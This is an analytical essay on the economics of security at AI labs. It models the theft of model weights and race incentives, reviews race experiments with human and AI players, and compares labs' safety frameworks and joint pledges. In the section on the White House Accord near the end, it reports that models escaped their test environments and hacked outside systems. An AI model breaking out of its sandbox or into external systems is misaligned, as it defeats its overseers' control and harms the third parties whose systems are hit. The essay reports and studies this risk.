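*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI and cyber defence, describes a targeting externality. When one defender spends money to avoid being the attacker's best target, the others become more attractive targets, so defenders as a group can spend too much on this kind of protection. They also spend too little on work that helps everyone, such as combining warning signs from several organisations to detect an attack that none could recognise alone.

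The pressure to avoid being the easiest target may be useful among AI labs. Once the first lab has tightened its security, the second can cut its own risk from 60 percent to 5 percent by doing the same. Even a lab that cares only about its own secrets might do this, and it would also reduce the overall chance of a leak. Until the second lab acts, the danger is that the first feels safe while a spy is no less likely to succeed overall than before.

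Whether attackers have to choose between labs depends on the size of the operation. On RAND's estimates, a leading cyber power can attack every frontier lab with the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop. A lab that reaches SL4 should therefore reduce the total risk, much as in the example with independent attacks. The largest operations are much scarcer, so if only one lab went on to SL5, it might mainly divert them to other labs.

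An attacker also considers what a target is worth. In *The Adversarial Discount*, the attacker picks the defender with the highest value multiplied by the chance of success, who may not be the weakest. With the probabilities above, a spy service with one attempt would still attack a hardened leader if it valued the leader's model more than six times as much as an unhardened rival's.

### If one lab is far ahead

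When only one lab has a model worth stealing, its rivals' security hardly matters. The lab cuts the chance of a serious leak from 60 percent to 10 percent by tightening its own security alone.

Most situations fall between this and two equal labs. Let *v* be the harm from a theft of the second lab's model, as a share of the harm from a theft of the leader's. Assume the state attacks both labs and gains nothing from the weaker model if it also steals the better one. If the leader hardens first, the expected harm falls by 0.5 − 0.3*v*. If the second lab then hardens too, it falls by a further 0.45*v*.

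| Value of the second lab's model to a thief | Reduction when the leader hardens | Further reduction when the second lab hardens |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 20% | 45% |
| Half as much | 35% | 22.5% |
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |

(Both reductions are percentages of the harm from a theft of the leader's model.)

Leads on public benchmarks have been brief, so a thief who wanted a strong general model could have tried to steal one from either OpenAI or Anthropic. A particular ability can be much scarcer. For example, a state that wanted the hacking ability of Mythos Preview would have found other labs' models a poor substitute.

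Algorithmic insights may also be less interchangeable than finished models. Two labs can reach the same score by different methods, so a thief who has stolen one lab's methods can still gain from stealing the other's. A rival can't leak a lab's insights unless it has discovered them itself or hired someone who knows them. This gives a lab more reason to guard its insights even if its rivals don't guard theirs, although doing so probably disrupts research more than guarding weights does.

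### Could better security make the race worse?

Some people argue that secure weights would encourage labs and governments to race. The forum post *Hot Take* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, whoever first built an AI as capable as people could dominate everyone else, so all would race to be first. Each improvement in security moves the world a little closer to the second extreme.

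A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose two labs race for a prize worth 1. The loser gets nothing unless it steals the winner's model, in which case they split the prize equally. If theft succeeds with probability *t*, the winner's expected payoff is 1 − *t*/2 and the loser's is *t*/2, so winning is worth 1 − *t* more than losing. If stronger security cuts *t* from 60 percent to 10 percent, this difference rises from 0.4 to 0.9, more than doubling each lab's incentive to win.

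Forethought reaches the opposite conclusion by considering the length of the lead. A leading lab whose weights are easy to steal cannot count on staying ahead, so it has little time to spare for safety work. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, that lead is worth an average of 2.4 months when theft has a 60 percent chance of success and 5.4 months when the chance is 10 percent. Better security therefore gives the leader time to slow down, and Forethought thinks it would probably reduce racing.

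Both effects grow with 1 − *t*, so better security strengthens both, but the second occurs only when one side has a lead to protect. If the two sides are level, better security raises the prize without giving either side spare time. The worry about racing is therefore most convincing when the contest is close, and Forethought's reply is most convincing when one side is clearly ahead.

The calculation also assumes that the thief is the rival lab. If a foreign state is the only thief, a theft does not give the losing lab the winner's prize. Stricter security would then have little effect on competition between American labs. It would matter mainly in competition with that state, where the size of the lead is a separate question.

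The claim that easy theft removes the reason to race fits poorly with what has happened. *Hot Take* itself considers it almost certain that states could steal OpenAI's models, and notes the puzzle that investors still put $40 billion into the company in one funding round. The likely explanations are that a stolen model soon becomes outdated, that the thief needs a great many chips to use it widely, and that a foreign intelligence service cannot easily take over a lab's paying customers. Anthropic's revenue has also grown very quickly, although no public estimate puts any whole lab at SL4. So today's weak security does not seem to discourage labs from racing, and it leaves their models open to a thief who may be more reckless.

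Gan's result that full and immediate publication would end the contest does not support the case for easy theft either, because theft reveals everything to the thief alone. The other labs learn nothing and go on competing with each other as before.

Concern about the side that falls behind is better founded. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. A leading lab with strong security may feel able to slow down, while a rival that can no longer steal from it may take more risks.

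Strict security also hides a lab's progress. *Information Hazards in AI Races* presents a model in which knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous only if winning is highly decisive. Otherwise the knowledge helps on balance because it leads some competitors to race less, so secrecy could make the race more dangerous. A lab can avoid much of this problem by letting outsiders test its models and publish the results, since test scores don't reveal the weights or methods.

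*Hot Take* leaves misuse out of its main argument and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse. It also suggests that companies might refuse to create a dangerous capability if they knew thieves would get it. That would be a good reason for restraint, but it may not persuade a lab that expects its rivals to build the capability anyway.

### What would make labs harden together

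*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: each company trusts the others to do their part, gains a lot if all cooperate, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation, and suffers badly if nobody cooperates. The paper, written while all three worked at OpenAI, discusses safety, security and social effects together, but the conditions can be applied to the two-lab example.

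Let *D* be a lab's own loss when a thief takes its model, including lost trade secrets. Let *S* be the further loss to each lab when an equally good model leaks from either of them. Hardening costs *c*, and for the moment it does not slow research. With independent attacks:

- A lab hardens alone if *c* is below 0.5*D* + 0.20*S*.
- It hardens beside a hardened rival if *c* is below 0.5*D* + 0.45*S*.
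- Both are better off if both harden when *c* is below 0.5*D* + 0.65*S*.

| Cost of hardening | If only the shared loss matters (*D* = 0, *S* = 1) | If both losses matter equally (*D* = 1, *S* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each hardens whatever the other does | Below 0.20 | Below 0.70 |
| Each hardens if it expects the other to | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.95 to 1.15 |
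| Neither hardens, and both are better off that way | Above 0.65 | Above 1.15 |

In the second row, the labs face a mutual assurance problem, also called a stag hunt. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues point out that any change to payoffs or trust that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

The more hardening costs, the more a lab has to trust its rival to harden too. If only the shared loss matters and a lab thinks its rival will harden with probability *m*, hardening is worth 0.20 + 0.25*m* to it. At a cost of 0.40, the lab has to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will harden. The threshold falls to 40 percent at a cost of 0.30 and 20 percent at 0.25. Better tools and public money for secure facilities would therefore reduce both what the labs spend and how much they need to trust each other.

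The slowdown from hardening has the opposite effect. A lab that hardens alone falls behind its rival, while two labs that slow down equally keep their positions. Suppose hardening costs 0.35 in money and the lost position is worth another 0.15. A lab then loses 0.50 by hardening when its rival has not, and saves 0.50 by dropping its security when its rival has hardened. Both figures are above 0.45, so an assurance problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues likewise expect close competition to make cooperation harder, because a company gains more by cutting corners when a rival is just behind. But they note that being first is sometimes only a small advantage, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

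Trust is harder to build for security than for most other precautions. A company can publish its safety tests, but a detailed description of its defences would help attackers. Askell and colleagues recommend openness but accept that companies should keep some information private. They suggest increasing openness in small steps, so that no company has much to gain by cheating at any one step. Two labs might first let the same outside inspector check their limits on outgoing data, then their code approval, then their staff vetting. They could also develop security tools together, which would save money and show each lab how serious the other was about security.

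The labs may bear little of the shared loss. If a foreign government steals a model from one American lab and uses it for spying or weapons research, the public suffers, but the theft may barely affect the other labs' business. *S* is then close to zero, and all three limits are close to 0.5*D*. The labs would not gain enough from each other's security to pay for it, so they have no bargain to make. The remaining problem is an ordinary externality, which calls for the government to require better security or help pay for it.

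A leader has the strongest reason to tighten security alone. If its rival's model would be worthless to a thief, the leader hardens whenever *c* is below 0.5(*D* + *S*). With *D* and *S* both equal to 1, the leader hardens when *c* is below 1, while one of two level labs does so only when *c* is below 0.70. *c* includes any loss of competitive position, which should be small for a lab with a long lead, since a rival that gains a month is still behind. Two level labs have a weaker case for acting alone, unless most of the loss from a theft would fall on the lab that was robbed.

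## Experiments with people and AI models playing race games

In the formal models, each lab chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. Real people may be more generous or more afraid of losing. Researchers have tested some of the models' predictions by paying volunteers to play simplified races and security games, and have recently run one of the races with AI models as players.

### A two-company race

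In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han paired strangers online and gave each an imaginary technology company to run. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players earned the same points per round as in Han's earlier model before any setback, for example 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds.

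The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. Domingos and Han set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The loser kept its round payoffs and faced no setback.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The table compares their choices after the first round with what two players could expect to earn in an average race.

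| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two careful players would earn almost nine times as much as two reckless ones, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but people were not. The 10 percent version, which Domingos and Han added later, produced somewhat more Unsafe choices.

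The rules help explain why the risk mattered so little. If a rival always chooses Safe in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. A tiny lead takes little risk and is worth a lot, much as in the winner-takes-all version of Han's model. The results therefore supported the prediction that competition tempts players into risks that leave both worse off.

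People's choices did not show the predicted sharp threshold. Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, the simulated players choose Unsafe 99.2 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98.0 percent at the middle one and 1.9 percent at the highest. Among people, the share of Unsafe choices varied by about 8 percentage points across the risk levels. The simulation matched people's choices better when Domingos and Han made the influence of payoffs 200 times weaker and added more random changes of strategy. A threshold calculated from payoffs, such as the level of theft risk at which a lab should harden its security, may therefore be a poor guide to when people change their behaviour.

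### Copying a rival and falling behind

A rival's last move predicted people's choices better than the level of risk did. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time. This fits the models in which labs respond to each other, and suggests that one competitor's recklessness or restraint can lead others to act the same way.

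The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead chose it again slightly more often. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned predictions had failed, and they caution that one round's choice may not have caused the next. The experiment gives only a little support to the worry that a lab that falls behind will cut corners.

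Their other failed prediction was that people more willing to take risks would choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, everyone chose one of six gambles, from a certain payment to a very risky bet. Those who picked riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe more often than the others.

### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reports results from the same game with AI players. They tested seven models, most of them small and cheap, each playing against a copy of itself. They give results by risk level for five of the seven, with 20 players per cell.

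| Player | Unsafe at 10% risk | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two were Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which chose Unsafe in 22 and 33 percent of the first five rounds, respectively, compared with 56 percent for people. After the first round, Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. That is close to the best plan for two players who cooperate, since both gain slightly from Unsafe when the risk is 10 percent and lose heavily from it when the risk is 90 percent. Playing against a copy of itself may have made this easier.

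People's play varied much more than any one model's. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as people, but its choices depended much less on its opponent's last move than theirs did. A similar average is therefore weak evidence that a model would stand in well for human players.

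How much risk an AI player takes also depends heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt. Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The experiments also included races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 percent. Han's earlier model had predicted more danger with more competitors, but neither rate rose steadily. This is a poor test of that prediction because adding players also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

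Some AI players may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game. It never chose Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. It is unknown how well the other seven models understood the game.

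### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In Domingos and Han's race, each player's risk of a setback depends only on their own choices. In experiments on interdependent security, one player's carelessness can hurt everyone, but the players aren't racing.

For *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2007), Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues recruited 520 people, mostly students. Each player had the same partner for ten rounds, then got a new one. Protection cost 12 points a round. The players were safe only if both paid; otherwise, both faced the same loss. In one version, each player was certain to lose 10 points if one was unprotected and 16 if both were. In the other versions, the loss depended on chance, but the expected loss was about the same.

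When the loss was certain, people paid for protection in 57 percent of decisions, even though this was a prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish players who know when the game will end should in theory never pay. When the loss was uncertain, they paid in 31 percent of decisions if they learned their partner's choice after each round, and in 35 percent if they learned only whether they had suffered a loss.

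People also protected themselves least against rare, large losses.

| Chance of a loss if one player is unprotected | Size of the loss | Decisions to pay for protection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 26% |
| 40% | 25 | 31% |
| 60% | 19 | 41% |

The players with a 20 percent chance of loss had slightly more to gain from joint protection than the others. With practice, people who faced certain losses cooperated more, while those who faced uncertain losses cooperated slightly less.

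The published version of the study, *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009), attributes much of this to luck. People reacted to whether they had just suffered a loss as well as to what their partner had done. According to the 2007 version, the odds that an unprotected player would pay in the next round were 1.4 to 1.7 times as high after suffering a loss as after escaping one, although the danger had not changed.

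This is a bad sign for protection against spies. A successful theft of model weights might be rare and very damaging, and the lab might never notice it. Managers who reacted like these players would spend too little on security until they learned of a theft, and perhaps too much for a while afterwards.

Knowing what a partner had done helped to maintain cooperation but did not raise its overall level. When both players had just paid, 88 percent paid again if they saw their partner's choice, compared with 79 percent if they had to work it out from the result. An outside evaluator who confirmed that a rival had kept its security high might have a similar effect, though these players learned only about past choices and had no reason to doubt the information.

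### When protection pays only if others join in

Other experiments gave players an assurance problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma. *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007) found that groups often failed to settle on protection when players had to decide simultaneously. Groups did better when players could move one after another, in an order that emerged during the game. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an earlier version of the experiment, in which groups of four could see each decision as soon as someone made it.

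Hess and colleagues' result suggests that being able to see others move can help, at least when the players are not also racing. This is encouraging for a lab willing to tighten its security first and let others check. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of stopping development, by contrast, fast detection could tempt each firm to wait for the other.

Groups also coordinated more often when players could prevent the largest threat to themselves by paying for their own protection, which fits the two-lab example in the previous section.

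*Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010) tested larger groups and two kinds of subsidy on 95 students. In the basic game, seven players each received 30 cents a round and could pay 4 cents to reduce their chance of losing 24 cents. A player who paid had a 38 percent chance of a loss if nobody else paid and an 8 percent chance if everyone did. Paying was worthwhile on average only if at least five of the other six players also paid.

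Theory predicts that such a group will settle into either full protection or none. Across all versions of the game, the groups reached one of these outcomes in only about 3 percent of the first 15 rounds and did not move steadily towards either. Players were no more likely to pay after a round in which paying would have been their best choice. But unprotected players were about 9 percentage points more likely to pay after a loss, the same reaction to bad luck that Kunreuther and colleagues found.

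Halving the price of protection for everyone worked much better, raising the share of players who paid for it by about 26 percentage points. It also meant that paying became worthwhile once three other players had paid, rather than five. This supports the argument that public money for secure hardware could make labs less dependent on each other's cooperation.

The other subsidy gave two of the seven players free protection, in the hope that the rest would buy it. It raised the share of the others who did so by only 6 to 9 percentage points, and the effect was not statistically significant in one of Shafran's three analyses. A fair test of whether a small coalition can tip a whole group into buying protection would have needed to subsidise five players, because paying made sense only once five others were protected.

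### From volunteers to companies

No experiment here combines a race, as in the race game, with a loss that spreads from one player to another, as in the security games. That combination makes security at AI labs a collective-action problem. People might care less about a shared loss if protecting against it also meant losing the lead, but these experiments cannot show how much less.

All these games also lack an attacker. A computer decides who suffers a loss, using odds that the players know or can work out. A real spy can study the labs' defences, attack the weakest one and try a new method after a failure. In the games, protecting one player never makes another player's loss more likely, but a lab that tightens its security may divert spies to its rival. Labs also have to guess the odds, and their guesses may differ widely.

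Players had little money at stake. Domingos and Han's players could earn a bonus of at most £5, and a loss in Shafran's basic game cost 24 cents. A lab that could lose billions of dollars might hire experts and think much harder about the risk, but the prize for winning would also be larger. Paying volunteers more would test only part of this, because they still wouldn't be risking a company.

A lab's decisions also pass through managers, lawyers, investors and a board. Some of them might stop a reckless choice that one person would make alone, while others might push for a faster release. A company also has a reputation to protect and competes with the same few rivals for years. The volunteers were anonymous and soon parted, so they had less reason to build trust.

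Finally, the players could not talk, sign agreements or inspect each other's defences. Labs can do all three, so the low rates of cooperation in some of these games are a poor guide to whether an agreement between labs would hold.

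## What the labs have promised each other and the public

Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, AI labs can make promises to each other and to the public. Since 2023 the leading labs have signed several joint pledges. Most have also published a safety framework, which names the dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and the protection it will add once a model has them. The frameworks show how companies see the security problem, although a company that finds strict security expensive has an interest in arguing that nobody can manage it alone.

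### How Google words its dependence on other labs

Google DeepMind, in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), called the security of frontier models a collective-action problem. It argued that one developer's protections benefit society much less if other developers do not adopt them, and urged developers to work towards common standards. This fits the earlier example of two equal labs, in which the second lab to tighten its security reduced the risk of a leak much more than the first did.

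Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* pairs dangerous abilities with RAND's security levels. Version 2.0 (2025) recommended SL2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI development, and SL4 for models that could automate it completely. Google adopted RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures. It also warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

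Google removed that warning from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Google still writes that its protections would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar ones, but the introduction no longer suggests that Google might hold back.

Google's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable now depend partly on rivals' security. Google can go ahead with a model whose security is below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models. The new wording also lets Google lower a recommended level when publicly available models are about as capable and have weaker security. The equivalent passage in version 2.0 referred to widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

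This is reasonable if a thief can get an equally good model elsewhere. But if two labs both applied the test, each could cite the other as a reason to stay at its current level.

Google still recommends SL4 for models that could automate the work of any of its AI research teams, provided the whole field adopts it. It writes that such security may have "substantial innovation costs". It gives a similar reason for recommending only a strengthened SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, though it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want these models. Google evidently believes that strict security slows research, but it gives no figures.

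Google also writes that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them. This claim is too strong, because a lab far ahead of its rivals can greatly reduce the risk of a serious leak on its own.

### Anthropic's two lists

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to acting on its own to follow the second list. The table compares the security parts of both lists with Google's recommendations. The two companies define the abilities slightly differently, so the rows match only approximately.

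| What a model can do | Google's recommendation | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | SL2 with extra measures | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | No separate level | Extend ASL-3 protections to this use | Roughly SL4 |
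| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 | Research projects on new security methods; central records of AI development | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate AI research fully | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | The same projects and records | Roughly SL4 |

Google and Anthropic disagree about the minimum security needed when AI greatly speeds up AI research. Google recommends SL3 and Anthropic SL4.

Anthropic considers this row's threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. By Anthropic's standard, frontier labs with such models should now have security near SL4, but no public estimate puts any whole lab at that level. Anthropic has not broken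 a promise, because SL4 appears only on the list for the industry.

Anthropic (2026) explained the split when it introduced version 3.0 in February. It had put the ASL-3 protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, but thought stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. Its experience with ASL-3 is useful evidence that moderate security need not slow a lab much. Its claim about stronger protections is less well supported, because it cited RAND's doubts about SL5 but recommends SL4, which RAND never described as out of reach.

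### Promises that depend on competitors

Three more promises in Anthropic's policy depend on what rivals do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This matches the earlier finding that a leader has the strongest reason to tighten its security alone.

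If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own work until it does. The third promise, which doesn't include a delay, is to make a significant effort to copy any single measure that works much better than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor.

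Neither of the promises to delay seems to apply now. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model in November, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else is close. Labs also reveal too little about their security for a rival to have strong evidence about all of them. If Anthropic had four competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have all the evidence it needs only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴), even if every competitor were careful.

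The second promise also has the structure of a stag hunt. If every lab adopted it, they could all keep it without any of them strengthening its security, because each would be waiting for evidence about the others.

Anthropic recommends SL4 with the unusual qualification that members of a credible, industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. It still recommends that labs defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime. The exemption is presumably there because a rival under the same enforced rules would handle a stolen model about as carefully as its developer, though the developer would lose trade secrets.

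How much effort this would save depends on who joined. If only American labs did, each could worry less about the others, but SL4 is needed mainly to stop foreign intelligence services, which would remain outside. The saving would be large only if the regime also bound the governments with the best spies and the labs trusted those governments to obey it. Until then, a state outside the regime could still steal from its least secure member.

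### OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies' 2025 frameworks treat rivals and cost in different ways. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

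OpenAI's last condition makes its clause safer than Google's. Two labs cannot each be stricter than the other, so they could not both use OpenAI's clause against each other, whereas they can match each other at a low level. OpenAI has also asked for rules that would bind its competitors. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework, which would build on recent and pending state laws.

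In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised that for its most dangerous models it would stop development and protect against theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The promise on theft did not mention matching rivals, but the commercial condition could excuse almost any shortfall, since a measure that lets a competitor overtake Meta is arguably not commercially practicable.

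In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of the same month, Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against cybercrime groups and insiders. It promised its highest level of security for the most dangerous models, but wrote that the necessary practices still needed work and investment. xAI claimed in August 2025 that it could already stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information. The claim does not cover states, and outsiders doubt even this limited claim, as the earlier estimates showed.

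### Three joint efforts before 2026

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House, and eight more companies joined in September. They promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which meant giving access only to staff whose jobs required it, watching for disloyal insiders and storing the weights securely. These are sensible basic measures, but they set no measurable standard, so a lab with 1,000 people who need the weights for their work could say it complied.

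The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They repeated the promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights from theft. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

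Each company sets its own thresholds for the last promise, so it is less strict than it sounds. Anthropic's later change shows how little the promise constrains a signatory. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic had implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and that it removed that language in February 2026. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether the change was compatible with what Anthropic had signed in Seoul.

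Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members publish technical reports together, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. Sharing this information does little to slow development, but the Forum does not inspect its members or require a particular level of security.

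### The White House Accord

The latest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Microsoft did not sign.

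The Accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. They should also make sure that models do not break into outside systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should test the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them.

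None of the layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to protect its weights from theft. The Accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta escaped their test environments, and it focuses on that danger. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the signing about building public confidence that the technology works as intended.

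The Accord's structure would still suit security well. An auditor who already has access to a lab's controls could also check how it limits outgoing data or approves code. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and they could use those meetings to agree on minimum security standards, as far as antitrust law allows. To solve the labs' problem with each other, however, the auditors would have to tell rivals whether a lab had passed, and under the Accord they report to the lab's own board.

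Breaking the Accord carries no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The Accord mentions possible later laws only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board might eventually provide an outside check.

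Basu adds that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, they might have dismissed warnings from a second internal team too, so the auditor and the board committee are the more valuable layers.

| Joint promise | Main signatories or members | What it requires on weight theft | Who checks | What a breach costs |
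|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight others later | Limited access, insider monitoring, secure storage | Each company itself | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Sixteen at first, including all six labs discussed here | Investment in protecting unreleased weights | Each company, against its own thresholds | Reputation |
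| Frontier Model Forum (since 2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | No set level; members share information | No inspections | Perhaps standing among members |
| White House Accord (2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | No duty reported | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Reputation |

Only one pledge has an outside check, and it lacks the definite commitments on theft that some other pledges make. The labs therefore share only a promise to take basic precautions, which falls well short of a minimum standard for defending against state attackers. The most detailed joint work on such attackers is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which no lab has to follow. In Gan's model, most of the reduction in risk came from a rule that bound every lab. Neither the pledges nor the draft standard does so.

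### Candour or excuse?

Labs that promise strict security only if others adopt it may be being honest about what they would do. Williams and Freund lean towards this view of Anthropic's policy. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used an exception to avoid pausing. They prefer what it did, which was to drop the promise and explain why. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive measures or a pause.

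Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. As Williams and Freund point out, all of Anthropic's promises were therefore already conditional.

Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could weaken them if rivals lacked them. It now starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This change matters because labs know so little about each other's security. A lack of evidence about rivals used to be a reason to keep security high, but under the new policy it leaves the weaker protections in place.

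Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic as an excuse, without copying the public reports Anthropic introduced at the same time. They argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, neither of which would have required SL4 or much delay. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

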